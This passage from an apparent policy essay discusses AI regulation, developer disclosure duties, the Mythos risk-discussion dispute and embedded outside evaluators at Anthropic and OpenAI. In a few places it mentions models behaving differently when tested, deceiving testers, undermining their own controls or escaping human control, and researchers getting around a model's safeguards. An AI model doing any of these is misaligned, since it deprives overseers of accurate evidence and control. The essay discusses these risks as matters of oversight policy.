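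*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser and formerly President Trump's AI czar, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is meant to control. Audits, embedded evaluators and waiting periods would cost Anthropic a small part of its budget, but they might stop a new competitor before it had earned anything. Applying the rules during training rather than at release would make this worse, because the costs would come sooner. Lawmakers could exempt small companies, as California does from most of SB 53, but a small company with a very dangerous model would then escape the rules. However, the plan would also give the government power over Anthropic's training runs, which a company interested only in holding back its rivals would be unlikely to want.

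Sacks had already argued in September that product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI companies (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). That would avoid giving officials a veto over new models. But because strict liability generally applies only once a product is supplied to others, it would put the least pressure on a developer that kept its most dangerous model to itself.

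Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and he would not let compliance with the regulations shield a company from liability. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes the plan from the opposite side to Sacks and calls even Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate". If that is right, a law requiring Anthropic's current practices would cover every access tier but demand too little at each.

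## Whether restricted access should lighten disclosure duties

A law that makes developers secure their weights and contain their tests works only if someone outside the company can find out whether they have done so. Anyone can check at least some of a developer's claims about a model on public sale. When access is restricted, most people know only what the developer tells them.

A developer could owe information to the public, regulators, the people it gives access to, and outside evaluators who examine its models and safety practices. A good reason for telling the public less may not justify telling a regulator less.

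### What the public needs to know

Many disclosure rules exist to help customers choose a product and use it properly. If only 50 companies can use a model, the developer can send them its test results directly, and nobody else has to decide whether to use it. This is a fair argument for not publishing how reliable the model is or what it is for, but it doesn't apply to dangers to bystanders. Someone who stole a hacking model could shut down a hospital that had never used it, and the hospital could prepare better if it knew what such a model can do.

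Publishing details can also help attackers. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, tells the developer about a security vulnerability before it tells the public. The policy applies this rule only to flaws that are reproducible, that malicious people could use to do near-term harm, and that have a feasible, specific fix. Most of the problems Transluce looks for are behavioral flaws, such as a model being unreliable or bad for its users' wellbeing, and the policy treats these separately. This approach supports withholding a few dangerous details until the developer has fixed the flaw, but not keeping a whole risk assessment secret.

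Restricting access weakens the argument that disclosure would help attackers, because a way around a model's safeguards is useless to someone who can't access the model. However, it might still work on a public model that shares the restricted model's weights, as Fable 5 does with Mythos 5.

Developers also want to protect trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about computing power and training as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive. But a training method is equally secret whether 50 people or 50 million use the resulting model. xAI makes the trade-secret argument against AB 2013, which covers only models offered to the public. Restricted access strengthens the argument only when the model's existence or abilities are also secret, since rivals could learn from them what is possible.

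### The scrutiny that comes with release

Public release gives a model thousands of unpaid testers. Researchers at Amazon, for example, got around Fable 5's safeguards within days of its release, even though outside groups had already tested them.

Outside testing can also help the developer. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would automate AI research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the company's report, but evidence gathered after the model's public release changed its view. METR also had private material, including five passages missing from the public version of the report and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. If Anthropic had limited the model to a few partners, it might have been right about the risk and still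 failed to convince METR.

Releasing a model doesn't reveal everything, though. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, and outsiders can't see those procedures at any access tier.

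*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) makes the strongest case for publishing evidence as well as conclusions. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control. An evaluator's verdict therefore rests on difficult judgments that other scientists should be able to check. Publication would also let companies copy each other's safety methods, which they find hard to share privately. It would bring in scientists who gain less from rapid progress than the companies' employees do, and it would expose evaluators who were too friendly to the company.

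Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. METR described its methods in the Hugging Face report but withheld its prompts and code. Her argument also depends on the science being immature. If evaluators had a reliable standard test for loss of control, the public could rely on a pass or fail result, much as airline passengers rely on safety certificates.

### The Mythos risk discussion

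Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview in April 2026 showed how easily restricted access can make a promise to the public unclear. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing the risks of its models. Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised a Risk Report every three to six months. It also promised to publish a "discussion" of how a new model changed the analysis in two situations:

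- when it publicly deployed a model that it judged significantly more capable than those in the latest report;
- within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significant risks "above and beyond" those of its public models.

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February. The company published its risk discussion 42 days later, on 7 April, when it announced the model. By then, many of its partners had been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic wrote that it had released the model to a small group of customers through a "limited research access program". The blog post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that the company probably broke its promise about public deployment and may have broken its promise about internal use.

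The policy didn't define public deployment. The post's author thinks it should include any use outside the company, and finds some support in the model's system card, where Anthropic cited the rule about releasing significantly more capable models to explain why it was publishing the discussion. That suggests the company thought the April release had triggered the rule, even though the public couldn't use the model. If access for some 40 additional organisations counted as public deployment, the author sees no principled reason why earlier access for launch partners such as Apple, Google and Microsoft would not.

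One commenter replied that a deployment is naturally "public" only if members of the general public can use the model. Anthropic might have copied the passage from an older system card, or written it while still planning a general release. Another commenter rejected this defence, saying that Anthropic should stop making ambiguous commitments if it didn't want people to hold it to them.

The commenter who defended Anthropic has the better reading of the policy's wording, since few people would call a trial by a dozen large companies public. But on that reading, the policy had no rule specifically for restricted releases, in which some outsiders can use a model and the public cannot. The critics have therefore shown a serious gap in the policy more clearly than a breach of it.

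The dispute over internal use is harder to settle. The 30 days ran from when Anthropic determined that the model posed significant extra risk, and the policy set no deadline for that determination. Anthropic could also argue that Mythos Preview never posed significant extra risk. It judged the risk from misalignment "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may or may not be a *significant* increase. The author was unsure too, and thought the matter minor except as a test of whether Anthropic could follow its own checklist.

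Anthropic did not reply in the discussion below the post. Five days before the announcement, it had changed the policy's wording to compare a model's risks with those of models in an earlier Risk Report, but it kept the word "significant".

SB 53's broader definition of deployment would avoid much of this dispute. A "research access program" might still fit the definition's exception for developing or evaluating a model, depending on what the partners were doing.

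The dates also matter to the partners, who ran the model for weeks before Anthropic published its discussion, though the company may have briefed them privately. A developer should have to brief partners on the day it gives them access, because they connect the model to their own systems and need to know how it has misbehaved in tests. It could reasonably ask them to keep the details confidential, as long as they remained free to report a danger to a regulator.

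### A confidential report and a public summary

A compromise is to give a regulator the full report and the public a summary. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has drafted a guide to writing such reports for models in internal use. A single report that follows the guide is meant to satisfy SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice. The guide is mainly for developers' safety and evaluation teams, but also for the regulators and auditors who have to judge their work.

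In the report, a developer would describe its safeguards and the risks that remain. IAPS lists indicators for each combination of three risk factors and two kinds of threat, one of which comes from insiders. A developer could usually report on just its most capable or most dangerous internal model. It would share the indicators about insiders mainly with regulators, in confidence, because publishing them could show a disloyal employee where the controls are weak. This is a better reason for secrecy than having few users, because it identifies who could exploit the information.

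The weakness of any summary is that the developer writes it. In its public August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. The company had treated two years of progress in one year as a warning threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR had read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

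METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's public sentence was a defensible summary of its own estimate, but it left out the doubt that readers most needed to know about. The public learned of that doubt only because METR could read both versions and comment on the difference.

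A regulator could do the same job if the law gave it the full report and the power to correct a misleading summary. California and New York require developers to send summaries of internal-use risk, so even the regulators there may not see the underlying evidence.

METR has also tried risk reporting that isn't tied to a model's release. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company and a public report after the companies had approved what it would disclose. Apart from a few removals noted in the public report, the companies took out nothing important to its conclusions. Reporting on a fixed schedule suits internal models because a developer can't delay disclosure by delaying release.

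Companies seem less willing to share evidence that would help their competitors. From August to October, METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could "accelerate other AI developers".

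That reason could serve safety, by slowing a race, or simply protect Anthropic's lead. Outsiders can't tell which, and they can't check the result very well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Readers can't judge which figure to believe without some of the evidence that Anthropic removed.

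The speed of a company's research also affects its power. If an unreleased model doubles that speed, its developer may be building a lead that no competitor or government can see. Lawmakers can respond without knowing the training methods, but they need a reliable figure for the speedup. The public has the same interest in that figure, even if nobody outside the company ever uses the model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

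In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. The arrangements the two companies announced that autumn differ considerably.

Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. It encourages employees to talk to the METR staff as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what Anthropic removed.

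OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Each organisation has a defined task, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

| Evaluator | What it can see | What the developer can keep out of its public reports |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams can see | Material in preset categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture |
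| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, including unreleased ones, with training data, test results and monitoring records | Confidential information, and what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of a model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with records of its behavior | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
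| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Confidential information |

The terms of Transluce's pilot with OpenAI limit public disclosure about the kind of model outsiders know least about. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its staff will spend six weeks with several models, at least one of which only OpenAI uses. They can read that model's raw reasoning but can't publish their results on it. The unredacted findings will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the company's own overseers will learn of any problem, but regulators and the public may not. Transluce, which isn't taking payment from OpenAI, can still publish which requests for access OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

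Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work essential. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI can't ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavorable. If OpenAI declines to confirm what an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report that it declined. These rights make it harder for OpenAI to hide that evidence is missing, though they don't give readers that evidence.

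Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who pointed out that only two of the assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance can contact Apollo, but Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything substantive with them, so a worried employee might well stay silent. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that the field has no standards yet, and that the company expects to deepen its relationships with the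 assessors.

In September, OpenAI asked for time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A short delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that a model deceived its testers, because OpenAI may not be able to fix that quickly and regulators would want to know about it at once.

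The formal terms don't always predict how much readers get to see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, but the company removed nothing. Two weeks later, METR published its study of research speed with most of the best evidence missing. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that study, so the study doesn't show how the narrower categories will work.

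Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a research centre that also hosts AI company staff. Gyges compares these ties with accounting, where an auditor who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally have a conflict of interest. Most importantly, Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

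The terms Anthropic published a month after Gyges wrote address only part of this problem. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially, but friendships are harder to regulate. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't end its examiners' access because that access is required by law. Anthropic has moved one decision away from its managers. According to Signal and Syntax, an April policy change lets its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent governance body, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

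### Choosing the partners

A developer may also owe information to the people it refuses access. Anthropic's launch partners for Mythos Preview included the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks and the bank JPMorganChase. A rival security company or bank could not use the same model to search its own software. Anthropic named these partners but described the 40 or so others only as organisations that build or maintain critical software. An organisation that fitted this description but was left out had no obvious way to know why.

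Secrecy was easier to defend in the first weeks, because Anthropic had to choose participants quickly and inviting applications would have revealed the model before defenders had begun their repairs. Once a programme is public, applicants should be able to read the criteria. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published many of the conditions for their cyber and biology programmes, such as security controls and a legitimate purpose.

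American law doesn't usually require a company to explain why it turned a customer away. In *United States v. Colgate* (1919), the Supreme Court recognised that businesses are generally free to choose whom they deal with, although discrimination and monopoly law limit that freedom. But a bank that refuses someone credit must give its specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them, partly because a refusal can do lasting damage and may conceal discrimination. Access to a model that finds flaws in critical software could become comparable in importance to access to credit.

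A developer could tell a rejected applicant which published condition it failed but not how it found out, because a full explanation might teach a criminal how to pass the next time. It could also say whether the problem was risk or a shortage of computing power. A hospital with weak account security could then fix that and reapply, while one refused for lack of capacity would know to look for another tool. In the few cases where giving any reason would help an attacker, an independent reviewer could check the decision in private.

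Explaining a refusal of access matters more when the government is involved. A federal agency that denies a written application must normally give brief grounds, but a company that consults the same agency before refusing a customer has no such duty. When Anthropic consults the government about a sensitive application, a rejected applicant may not know whose objection it needs to answer. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from the rule requiring agencies to give grounds, so an organisation missing from the Commerce Department's June list of approved Mythos 5 users couldn't have used that rule to demand an explanation. Foreign public bodies are in an even weaker position, as the EU's cybersecurity agency found while waiting for access to Mythos.
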